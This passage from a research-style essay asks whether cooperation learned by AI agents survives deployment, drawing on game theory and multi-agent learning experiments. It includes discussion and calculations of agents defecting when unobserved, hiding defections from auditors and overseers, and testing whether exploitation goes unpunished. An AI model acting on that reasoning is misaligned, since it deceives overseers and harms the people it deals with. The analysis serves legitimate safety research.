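If a model counts every point equally, those chances correspond to γ = 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25 (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds, which has little effect). The threshold formula then gives the values in the second column.

| Chance of ending after each round | Threshold for p | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
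|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.00, so no belief is enough | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini had the same weights throughout, yet it went from cooperating in most rounds to almost never cooperating when the incentives changed. GPT-4o-mini behaved much more like a fixed policy. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, it never defected first in 194 decisions. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% figure but argued for cooperating anyway because this could build trust if the game went on. By the third phase, no copies of GPT-4o-mini remained, while Gemini had grown from 2 copies to 16 out of 24.

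This is good evidence that a language model can stop cooperating without any change to its weights, but weaker evidence that a model would work out on its own that it should stop. The researchers put the crucial number in the prompt and told the models that only their score mattered. They also ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now far behind newer ones.

The models' written explanations provide a further hint. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time if its explanation mentioned how long the game might last, and 81.6% if it didn't. With a 10% chance, there was almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if thinking about the future changed Gemini's decisions only when the game was likely to be short. However, the figures come from a sample of explanations labelled by other language models, and a model's stated reasons may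 not be the real reasons for its choices.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested whether models can notice a change in a co-player from play alone, which is closer to the second row of the earlier table. They gave models the history of an iterated prisoner's dilemma and switched the opponent's strategy partway through. The models took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust, compared with 5.4 for human players. That comparison is unreliable, because there were only ten human players and the paper contradicts itself about which group adapted faster. The models' own speed is more informative, and it suggests that a few rounds of new evidence can be enough for them to adjust.

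But most of this adjustment was self-defence. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20%. Against highly cooperative opponents, Singh and colleagues report, the models often settled into mutual cooperation, even though a player can get 5 a round instead of 3 by defecting against an opponent that never retaliates. Perhaps the models never tried defecting and so never learned that it would go unpunished, or perhaps they preferred to cooperate. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but either way premise 2 looks too strong as a description of these models, because they reacted to evidence that cooperation no longer benefited them but didn't reliably look for a strategy with a higher payoff.

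An agent that keeps choosing whatever earns it the most doesn't have to end up defecting, either. One of the hand-written strategies in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros is a plain version of the belief-updating agent. It assigns probabilities to four kinds of opponent, revises them by Bayes' rule after every move, and plays a best response to the most likely kind. The agent in the worked example instead weighs both possibilities. In a tournament that included the newer language models, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, this strategy grew from 2 copies to 7, more than any other player. In a later tournament, it cooperated 99.6% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, but only 3.6% of the time after a round in which its opponent exploited it.

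### When deployment rewards cooperation

The proposal's defenders answered each part of the objection. In one answer, ozb suggested training a "conscience" in the simulation and then freezing it, so that it would set goals for a "brain" that kept updating its beliefs. The objector accepted that this would remove the problem with runtime learning, but doubted that goals learned in such a simple world would make sense in the real one. Whether fixed preferences would hold up inside a general agent is a question about RL pretraining as a whole. The reply drops premise 1 but does not dispute the reasoning about beliefs.

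Another participant targeted premise 3 instead, aiming to make cooperation more useful than defection for almost any goal an agent might have, both during and outside training. In the worked example, that means changing the payoffs or the chance of punishment. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 a round instead of 3, the threshold would fall from 0.56 to 0.28. Even the agent that had seen its co-player leave a defection unpunished, with p at 0.29, would then do slightly better by cooperating.

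Deployment can also raise p. The same participant pointed out that people can check complete logs of an AI's actions and reasoning, far more thoroughly than they can check another person. The objector doubted that anyone could read all of a system's thinking, and asked how overseers would know that the unread parts contained no plans to deceive. But even a record of actions alone would make a defection harder to hide. An agent that trained among unobservant partners and then moved to a place with careful auditors should update towards cooperation, by the same reasoning that would lead a cooperator to defect if p fell.

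In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini became somewhat more cooperative when its co-players changed. After they replaced most of the hand-written strategies with more language models, Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time, up from 85.2% in the earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending. They suggest that Gemini recognised more sophisticated opponents and saw that cooperation would be worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that the new line-up left out several strategies that defect without provocation, so Gemini had less defection to retaliate against.

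The objector eventually granted that altruism can develop where cooperation brings high rewards and resources are not scarce, but still worried that agents would later face an environment with low rewards for cooperating and strong competition for resources. By then the two sides mostly disagreed about what the world would be like after deployment, which reasoning about the agent cannot settle.

A different defence relies on the agent's foresight. A follow-up post, *More thoughts resulting from my previous post*, lists values to train into agents, including "never assume you're the smartest/strongest thing you'll ever meet". An agent with this value might hold back even if it could safely exploit everyone around it, because something more powerful could arrive later and judge it on its record.

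It is easy to add this to the example. Let the co-player be a known pushover, so that defecting pays 5 a round, and let there be a chance h after each round that a stronger agent arrives. From then on, the stronger agent sees to it that a past defector gets 1 a round and a past cooperator gets 3. Write w for the share of the discounted future that falls before the arrival, which works out as (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − h)). Defecting is then worth 5w + (1 − w), or 1 + 4w, while cooperating is worth 3 throughout. Cooperating is at least as good when w is no more than one half, which means

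h ≥ (1 − γ) / γ.

At γ = 0.9, the agent should cooperate if it believes the chance of such an arrival is at least 11% per round. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance is enough. An agent that is far-sighted enough could therefore treat weaker agents well because of an arrival that probably won't happen for a long time, even if training hasn't made it fond of them.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on h, the agent's belief about how likely it is to meet a stronger agent. An agent that has become more capable and gone years without meeting anything stronger has reason to lower h. The stronger agent also has to find out about past defections. If it would discover them only half the time, and otherwise treated the agent as a cooperator, the chance of meeting it would have to be twice as high for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the agent is good at hiding its defections, the required chance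 might be higher still.

Concealment was also the objector's main concern in the later discussion. If an agent can gain by a bad action and thinks it can escape punishment, it will take the action, and learning to behave well except in those cases is not much harder than learning to behave well always. The community of agents also could not become so vigilant that nobody tried. Training maintains the ability to catch rogues only while there are rogues to catch, and past some point both hiding and detecting take more effort than they are worth. The objector expected the system to settle at a stable number of rogues, some of whom would never be punished, as human societies live with a certain amount of crime. The proposer thought that sounded right, and claimed only that this outcome could be made better than any other that seemed plausible.

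## What theory guarantees when every agent is learning

An agent that cooperates because it fears punishment may be wrong about the punishment and never find out. In the worked example, cooperating reveals nothing about the co-player, so an agent that starts 80% sure it faces a punisher will still be 80% sure after a thousand rounds with a co-player that never punishes.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) named this kind of situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. In an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including after moves that nobody makes.

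Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call this kind of false belief a superstition. Their theory assumes that players don't try to influence a particular opponent's later behaviour, for instance because they keep meeting new opponents. To apply it to the orchard, we can count the whole repeated game with one partner as a single play, after which the agent changes partners.

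Superstitions seem to matter in practice, at least among people. In laboratory ultimatum games, Proposers usually offer close to half the money. A Proposer who always does so never learns which lower offers Responders would have accepted. Fudenberg and Levine found that Proposers unknowingly gave up three to five times as much money by not finding a better offer as Responders knowingly gave up by rejecting low offers.

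### How an agent finds out

An agent can keep a false belief that defection will be punished only while it has no evidence of what happens after a defection. Many reinforcement learning algorithms occasionally choose a random action, which is enough to produce that evidence. An accident like the one in the orchard is also enough, as is seeing a co-player leave someone else's defection unpunished.

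An agent may also test its belief on purpose. Suppose it will meet a series of partners that are all copies of one model, so either all of them punish defection or none does, and suppose they don't share information about the agent. With the earlier payoffs, defecting against the first partner earns an expected 2.12 a round instead of the 3 from cooperating, a loss of 0.88. But there is a 20% chance that none of the partners punishes, in which case the agent can earn 5 a round instead of 3 in every later match. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 a round in each later match, so the test is worth making if at least three more matches of the same length will follow. With the same beliefs, the agent should cooperate if it will meet only one partner.

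A patient agent therefore has more to lose from punishment by its current partner, but it also has more time to use what it learns. Fudenberg and Levine report that sufficiently patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what follows a single departure from normal play, but false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can still survive. For example, an agent might learn that greed brings retaliation but never learn that handing back some apples would have ended it.

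A little evidence can also mislead. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investors move all their money to the other. The agency concludes that a country without monopolies gets nothing, while a country with monopolies averages a welfare of 3.3. If both countries refused at the same time, the investors would stay and each country's welfare would be 4, but that never happens, so the evidence keeps supporting the wrong policy.

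A general agent may not be able to reason its way to the truth. Fudenberg and Levine discuss players who know each other's payoffs and work out what their opponents would do after an untried move. This exposes many empty threats, but in the orchard it would probably have the opposite effect. A co-player facing constant defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so an agent that assumed its partner was rational would reasonably, but wrongly, expect the pushover to retaliate.

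### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which every player learns. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. The key assumption is that the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players choose. Roughly, a player must not have ruled out anything that can happen. It is enough for each player to give the others' true strategies positive probability. The players then come to predict future play accurately, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

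Simple arithmetic shows why the predictions improve. Suppose a player starts by giving a 1% chance to its co-player's true strategy, which involves no randomness. The product of the probabilities the player gave to each move it went on to see can never fall below 0.01, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Every round in which the player gave the actual move a chance of one half or less cuts this product at least in half. There can be at most six such rounds in the entire game, since a seventh would bring the product below 0.01.

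However, the predictions only have to be right about what actually happens. Our agent paired with the pushover predicts every one of its partner's moves correctly from the first round, because both kinds of co-player it considers possible would cooperate. A superstition can therefore last forever without contradicting the theorem.

Even if the agents reach an equilibrium, it may not be a cooperative one. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. The players follow an agreed pattern and punish anyone who departs from it. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. The players could therefore settle on mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but they could also settle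 on a pattern in which both cooperate in half the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest, which gives the exploiter an average of 4 and the other player 1.5. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

Which of these the players reach depends on their initial beliefs. Suppose two players each think the other will almost certainly defect in every round, with only a 5% chance that it is a punisher, which begins by cooperating. With γ = 0.9, cooperating once, and continuing only if the other player cooperated too, is worth 1.005 a round. Defecting from the start is worth 1.02. Both therefore defect, which confirms their beliefs, and each keeps getting 1 a round. If both had started at 7%, both would have tried cooperating, even though each thought the other would probably defect.

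Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that Kalai and Lehrer's condition doesn't guarantee even approximate equilibrium play when the game is long but finite. Most deployments end at some point, so this limits what a developer could conclude from the theorem.

### Why the right beliefs are hard to have

The assumption about beliefs is more demanding when all the players have to satisfy it at once. Suppose two agents each think the other is either a punisher or a pushover, and each gives the punisher a probability of only 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.56, so each decides to defect in every round, a strategy neither had considered the other might use. After one round, both have seen something they had given a probability of zero, so they can no longer use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

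If they had included "always defects" among the possibilities, their best responses might have changed too, perhaps to a strategy still missing from the list. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this problem is hard to escape. He considered players whose beliefs meet a diversity condition called neutrality, which roughly requires a player that thinks one strategy possible to allow for similar ones. In many infinitely repeated games, each player with such beliefs chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result, showing that for a large class of games no beliefs are at once learnable, diverse, and consistent with what the players go on to do.

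*Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which the players lack some information about the game itself. In these games, the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to an equilibrium.

Learning can still succeed despite these results. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players only need to be able to learn the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy they consider possible, as Nachbar required. With this weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games, where the players mainly need to settle on the same choice. In the example above, two agents that each gave the punisher an 80% chance would both have cooperated in every round, as a pushover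 does, so the other's actual behavior would have been among the possibilities each considered.

### Partners that no algorithm can reliably learn to work with

An agent might do without beliefs about its partner's strategy and learn from results instead, trying different courses of action and keeping the best. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether this can work with any partner that is willing to cooperate. They measured success by adaptive regret. If V(π, φ) is the long-run average payoff of an agent with strategy π and a partner with strategy φ, and E is a finite set of alternative strategies, then the regret is

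R = max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

The first term is what the agent would have earned by using the best alternative from the beginning, given how the partner would have reacted to it. A more common measure of regret holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out the agent's effect on its partner.

Some partners make regret unavoidable for a rather dull reason. In this example of Loftin and Oliehoek's, the numbers are the agent's payoffs.

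| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays top | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays bottom | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays left as long as the agent plays top, but switches to safe forever if the agent ever plays bottom. Another plays right as long as the agent plays bottom, but switches to safe forever if the agent ever plays top. The agent can't tell which partner it has until it moves, and either first move would make one of them play safe forever. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives it 1.5 on average instead of the 2 it could get if it knew its partner.

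So Loftin and Oliehoek consider only partners they call open-ended. If the agent commits to one of the alternatives in E from any point onward, its long-run average payoff with such a partner is the same whatever happened before. The agent can therefore recover from early mistakes, but it may need a very long time to see how well a choice works. For example, a partner using fictitious play gives a best response to the average of the agent's past moves. After a thousand rounds of top, the agent would have to play bottom for more than a thousand rounds before this partner changed its response. Earlier algorithms guarantee no regret only if the waiting time has a fixed limit or grows slowly, and fictitious play doesn't meet that condition.

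Forgiveness turns out not to be enough. Imagine that two players each press one of N buttons, and both earn 1 if they press the same one and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for N of at least 3 and any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against which the agent's regret is at least

½ [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²,

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. With three buttons the bound is about 0.06, and with ten it is about 0.32. It approaches one half as the number of buttons grows, in a game where the most anyone can earn per round is 1.

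The proof constructs a partner tailored to the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm always settles on one button eventually. The partner presses buttons at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, it always matches the button the agent was least likely to choose and responds to any other button at random. The agent usually stays with its own button and earns 1/N a round on average, although it could have earned 1 by switching to the button the partner always matches.

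If the algorithm never stops switching buttons, the partner calculates how long the agent will probably stay with its current button and presses at random for at least that long before it begins to match. Any button would have worked if the agent had stuck with it, but the agent nearly always switches too soon. An algorithm may also settle in some runs and keep switching in others. One of the two partners still causes it regret, and the formula gives the smallest regret such an algorithm can achieve.

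This matters when deciding whether to freeze an agent or let it keep learning. An agent that stops adapting can miss a partner that becomes cooperative later, and one that keeps experimenting can make a patient partner start over each time. Both failures can occur without a conflict of interest, since all the agents in the button game share the same goal.

But the result concerns the worst case. The partner has to know the agent's algorithm in advance, and few real partners would work that hard to be unhelpful in a game with shared goals. For algorithms that may not settle, the partner's calculation may even be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

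Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts for a reason. In one version, the partner chooses the simplest strategy among those that do best given its beliefs about the agent. A partner certain that the agent would play top would then have no rule for what to do after bottom. The other version sorts strategies into levels. Level 0 strategies ignore the other player's behaviour, level 1 strategies adapt to those, and higher-level strategies adapt to strategies that are themselves adaptive. An agent could assume that its partner stays below some level, which might exclude the pathological partners in the proof while allowing quite sophisticated ones. Loftin and Oliehoek did not show that any algorithm succeeds under either assumption.

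### Developers who choose the learners

An agent may have better prospects if the developers have agreed on something before their agents meet. In the game between developers that Clifton described, which he calls a learning game, each developer's only move is to choose a learning algorithm σᵢ. The payoff Vᵢ is the long-run reward that the developer's agent earns while all the algorithms learn and act together. A learning equilibrium is an equilibrium of this game, so for every developer i and every other algorithm σ′ᵢ that it might have chosen,

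Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the algorithms of all the other developers.

This requirement is stronger than requiring the agents' final policies to be best responses to each other. Two naive learners might reach such policies even though one developer could have earned more by submitting a different learner, perhaps one that steered the other agent towards an outcome better for itself. Two agents that always cooperate also fail to meet the requirement, because either developer could replace its agent with one that learns to exploit the other agent.

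Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft, construct algorithms that pass it. The developers first agree on a welfare function, such as the sum of their rewards, which measures how good an outcome is for all of them together. Time is then divided into blocks. In a normal block, an agent spends some steps learning the policy that maximises welfare and the rest following it. If the other agent departed from the scheme during the previous block, the agent instead learns and follows a punishment policy that holds down the other's best possible payoff. Punishment ends once the other agent has gone a full block without defecting. Permanent punishment would also deter defection, but a single mistake would then end cooperation for good.

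Clifton and Riché prove that two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and reach at least a local maximum of welfare. They assume that each agent can check whether the other's actions come from the agreed algorithm, that the agents estimate good policies quickly enough, and that no early event affects the game forever. They also assume that punishment leaves an agent worse off than cooperation would. This last condition would fail if an agent's abilities grew until it earned more alone than with its partner.

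Perfect checking is unlikely between rival developers. Without it, an agent needs a switching rule for when to start punishing, based on the available evidence. It might switch when the other agent takes an action that the cooperative policy wouldn't, when its own average reward falls too far below what cooperation should bring, or when a trained model puts the probability of cooperation below some limit. An overly sensitive rule will lead agents to punish honest partners for bad luck, while an overly lax one lets a partner profit from small defections.

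Clifton and Riché tried a statistical version called L-TFT, for "learning tit-for-tat". An L-TFT agent tests whether the other player's recent actions are better explained by a cooperative learning algorithm or by an unrestricted policy fitted to those actions. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, two L-TFT agents reached full cooperation. When paired with a naive learner, an L-TFT agent punished it, and both ended up defecting. The test distinguished these two kinds of partner, but the agents in this experiment knew the learning rate that a cooperative partner would use.

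### Agreeing on an equilibrium and on a prior

Developers who all want cooperation may still build agents that fight, because there are many ways to cooperate. Clifton illustrates this equilibrium selection problem with a lopsided game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield and both suffer badly if neither does. If the players take turns yielding, the first player averages a payoff of 1.75 per round and the second 0.5. If the first instead yields in twelve of every nineteen rounds and the second in the other seven, each averages about 0.9. Both patterns can be equilibria, and a developer could defend either as fair. But if one developer's agent expects turn-taking and the other's expects equal payoffs, each will sometimes punish as a defection what the other considers its rightful turn.

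Agreeing on a welfare function narrows the agents' choice of policies but may not settle it, because several sets of policies may maximise the same function. The agents may also have private information about their payoffs, abilities or commitments, in which case they need beliefs about what they can't observe. Clifton calls the difficulty of making those beliefs compatible the prior selection problem.

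In his example, one agent demands resources from another and may have committed to harming it if it refuses. Suppose the target loses 4 by giving in and would lose 10 if harmed. It should then give in if it puts the probability of a real commitment above 0.4. If the threatener puts this probability at 0.6 and assumes the target does too, it expects the target to give in, so it commits. But if the target's estimate is only 0.2, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. With a shared prior, this wouldn't happen in the example, because the threatener would commit only when the target was going to give in.

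More observation may not remove such a disagreement, as with the Responder in the ultimatum game. Developers could therefore agree on how their agents will form beliefs. Clifton suggests that both agents adopt the probability that best fits the evidence they have both seen, judged by a common standard. Averaging the agents' own estimates would be simpler, but the target would have an incentive to understate its estimate.

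Rohin Shah thought this analysis misidentified the problem. He saw equilibrium selection and prior selection as cases of not knowing who your partner is. The best action depends strongly on the partner, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. Developers who could coordinate well enough to remove that ignorance might as well deploy one agent instead of two. He also worried that talking about priors and equilibria encourages solutions that rely on optimal agents and fail with the agents we actually get.

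Shah argued that two agents can't both escape the problem by modeling each other accurately, because the first agent's model would have to contain the second's model of the first, and so on without end. Michael Dennis, another participant in the discussion, replied that the standard solution in game theory is to give each agent beliefs about a common set of possible worlds, where the description of a world includes what every agent in it remembers. Beliefs about beliefs are then well defined, even if the agents start from different priors. Clifton added that the usual approach also gives the agents a common prior, which someone has to choose, so the prior selection problem comes back.

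One reply to the suggestion of deploying a single agent was that there can be good reasons to have many, such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. Their developers might agree on a few things in advance but not on every situation the agents could meet, so an agent could know a good deal about its partner and still fail to coordinate with it. Shah and his critics agreed that what agents don't know about each other matters. They differed more over whether developers should try to agree on priors beforehand, build agents that cope when those priors differ, or do some of both.

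## How agents that adapt to each other unsettle trained cooperation

Each agent that developers release changes the conditions other agents face, whatever the developers agreed on beforehand. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking systems have learned to make phantom reservations to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Each system does its job well by its own measure, but every restaurant is fully booked while tables stand empty and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

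Trivedi and colleagues call the cause endogenous non-stationarity, which occurs when deploying a policy π leads other agents to adapt in ways that change the deployed agent's rewards or the results of its actions. The rule for the next state, P(s′ | s, a), then becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), which depends on the policy. The second orchard is an example if the other picker learns to retaliate. A tit-for-tat partner wouldn't cause this shift, because it follows a fixed rule even though its moves vary.

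Trivedi and colleagues call the usual approach to building AI systems solipsistic, because developers treat the world as a source of data that doesn't react to the agent and expect deployment to resemble training. Naive learners fit this description. The approach creates a gap between performance in training and performance in deployment, which Trivedi and colleagues expect to grow as agents become more capable. An agent that exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour gives them a reason to abandon it, and the harder it exploits the pattern, the faster they will do so. The paper's term for this property is self-undermining. Adaptation can also tip a whole group into a worse equilibrium that is hard to leave. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that even an extremely capable system built this way is unlikely to be cooperative.

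### Does exploitation undermine itself?

The faster a co-player learns, the less an agent gains by exploiting it. Suppose that, with the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a co-player cooperates for n rounds, however badly the agent treats it, and then defects forever. An agent that always defects gets 5 in each of the first n rounds and 1 in each later round, for a discounted average of 5 − 4γⁿ per round. This is at least as good as the 3 it would get from lasting cooperation when γⁿ is no more than one half. The co-player would have to take at least 7 rounds to react when γ = 0.9, and at least 69 when γ = 0.99.

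Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system's policy in days, while people and institutions may take months or years to adjust. Their argument that exploitation undermines itself is weaker when others adapt this slowly, because an agent could profit from exploiting them for a long time first. The self-undermining is then a problem for everyone else, but it gives the agent little reason to hold back.

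Adaptation doesn't always lead to defection, either. One of the paper's recurring examples is pricing algorithms that learn, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. This harms customers, but the sellers have learned to cooperate with each other by adapting to each other. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" more broadly, for the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, so they count price-fixing as a failure. Their argument gives good reason to think that adaptation can upset trained behaviour, but not that it will usually turn cooperators into defectors in the narrower sense used here.

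An agent could learn to predict how others will adapt, but the paper argues that this is difficult because nobody has data on how people respond to a system that has never existed, people may change their behaviour if they know a system is predicting it, and the number of possible joint responses is enormous. These are good reasons to distrust predictions made before release, but an agent that learns after deployment collects some of the missing data. However, its own learning also gives the others something new to adapt to. The paper also argues that even perfect prediction would leave the people affected without a say. This objection to letting such a system make decisions for them would apply even if the system cooperated.

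Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that competition will weed out uncooperative systems. They argue that selection favours cooperators when partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain an agent or release it under another name. The punisher in the earlier example can't punish an agent it doesn't recognise. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that a single well-aligned system would still have to work among people, institutions and other algorithms, and that its designers would have ignored this until it was deployed. This is their answer to the objection that one such system would be easier to oversee than a crowd of interacting ones.

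### When noise alone ends cooperation

Agents can also stop cooperating even when none of them would gain by defecting against a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 5. A hunter who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets −5. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best response to a cooperative partner is to cooperate, so a hunter has reason to choose hare only out of fear that the other will too.

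If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5. This is at least 2 when q is 0.7 or more, so 0.7 is the threshold for cooperation.

Suppose both hunters have learned to hunt stag, but each still explores by choosing at random 40% of the time. Each then hunts stag 80% of the time, and both should keep doing so. But neither can see the other's policy, so each judges its partner by the last ten rounds. Such a partner has a 12% chance of hunting stag six times or fewer in any given ten rounds, and a stretch like that is more likely than not to occur within sixty rounds.

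When it does, the first hunter switches to hare and hunts stag only when exploring, about 20% of the time. The share of rounds in which the second hunter sees it hunt stag may then drop below seven in ten within two or three rounds, often before the first hunter has regained confidence. The second hunter then switches too. Each now sees the other hunt stag in about two of every ten rounds, far too few for either to switch back. Their average payoff falls from 2.8 a round to 1, although the game and the amount of exploration haven't changed.

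Judging by the last hundred rounds would cut the chance of such a false alarm to under 1%, but the hunters would take much longer to notice a partner that had really stopped cooperating.

### *The Price of Paranoia*

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, analyse this problem for agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it earned more than the agent's recent average. Write c for the payoff when both hunt stag, h for the payoff from hare and s for the payoff from hunting stag alone. The threshold is then

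p* = (h − s) / (c − s).

Close to the threshold, an agent learns very little from each round. If the partner hunts stag 75% of the time, stag beats hare by 0.5 on average, but stag's payoff in any round is either 5 or −5, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The agent would need about 300 rounds for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

The paper's instability result concerns an agent whose probability p of hunting stag starts a small margin ε above the threshold, with a partner that explores at rate δ. After t updates,

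p(t) ≈ p* + ε e^(−λδt),

where λ is the agent's learning rate multiplied by p*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a partner that explores 20% of the time, half the margin is gone after about 50 updates. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses, and that it can't recover once p falls below p*.

The formula supports a weaker claim, because the margin shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the collapse also requires a chance fluctuation. The collapse is permanent only if the partner stops hunting stag too. As long as the partner hunts stag more than 70% of the time, the agent gets more from stag on average and should learn to return to it.

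Making the agent more cautious about its payoffs would make things worse. Suppose it subtracts a quarter of the standard deviation from the average payoff of each action. Hare always pays 2, so its value stays the same, but stag loses value, and the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Ganguly and colleagues instead reduce how much the agent learns from an unpredictable partner. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag and multiplies every update from a stag hunt by a trust factor,

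τ = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)).

With β = 1, the factor is 1 for a completely predictable partner and 0.8 for one that seems to be tossing a coin. Both good and bad hunts with an erratic partner therefore change the policy less. Under the proof's condition, the threshold falls only if the agent's recent average reward is higher than the payoff from hare, so the method could protect cooperation that is going well but wouldn't help to start it. The protection is also small. By the paper's formula, the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.68 at β = 1, although its table of examples gives 0.58.

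The measured effect looks larger. Ganguly and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and added noise to the opponent's strategy. Agents with the trust factor hunted stag more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for ordinary PPO. But the opponent drew a new random strategy at every step instead of learning. Taken literally, this means it hunted stag about half the time on average. With the payoffs above, hunting stag would then yield 0 on average and hunting hare 2, so the higher figure may reflect a tendency to hunt stag regardless of the opponent more than well-judged cooperation.

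In another of the paper's tests, agents that simply maximised their average reward still chose stag more than 90% of the time, even with 40% partner noise, which counts against the collapse the paper predicts. The threshold is sound, but the evidence that collapse is inevitable is weak, and the remedy still needs to be tested with two agents that are both learning.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

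In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) tested agents that learn alongside each other. They placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0 each. If only one agent defected, it got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D, so a larger D gave agents more reason to defect. All the agents used and trained a single small network, which took an agent's last move and those of its neighbours and estimated the values of cooperating and defecting.

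The agents chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is now a temperature. Higher temperatures make choices more random. The temperature fell during training, and Weng and Lee measured exploration by B, the average temperature over the first half of that decline. After 95,000 training steps, they turned learning off and recorded how often the agents cooperated over another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They ran every setting 30 times.

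With D at 0.25, cooperation stayed relatively high for values of B up to about 0.2 and then fell steadily as exploration increased. Weng and Lee also found that the harshest dilemma in which the agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time became milder as exploration increased. Since they tested all the agents at the same low temperature, the difference must come largely from what the network had learned.

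Inside the network, the patterns of activity that led to cooperation and defection were partly separate after low exploration. After strong exploration, the patterns became diffuse, and those for cooperation shrank and grew unstable. The gap between the estimated values of the two actions also shrank almost to zero. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent with a gap of 0.05 picks the higher-valued action only 62% of the time. But with a gap of zero, it would pick each action half the time, so the shrinking gap can't by itself explain why defection came to dominate.

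Weng and Lee ruled out several simpler explanations. The value estimates stayed within normal bounds, which suggests that training had not broken down. The decline persisted when they changed the network's size, its memory of past experience, the discount factor, the loss function or the optimiser, and in populations of up to 2,500 agents. Cooperation also fell when D stayed the same, so the payoffs can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the grid with a modular or random network of neighbours made little difference, but small-world networks, which add long-range links, had low cooperation at every level of exploration.

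One of their checks is less convincing. To rule out random choices as the cause, they repeated the evaluation with agents that were supposed to always pick the higher-valued action. But they set the temperature to 1, which makes choices more random under their formula.

Weng and Lee think cooperation falls with exploration because one network has to learn from agents in different situations and at different stages of training. Four cooperating neighbours may be a sign of stable cooperation at one time and a passing accident at another, and the network's inputs don't distinguish the two. The best evidence for this is an experiment that gave the network two more inputs, the current temperature and how far training had progressed. With both inputs, cooperation rose slightly with exploration instead of falling. Either input alone was much less reliable.

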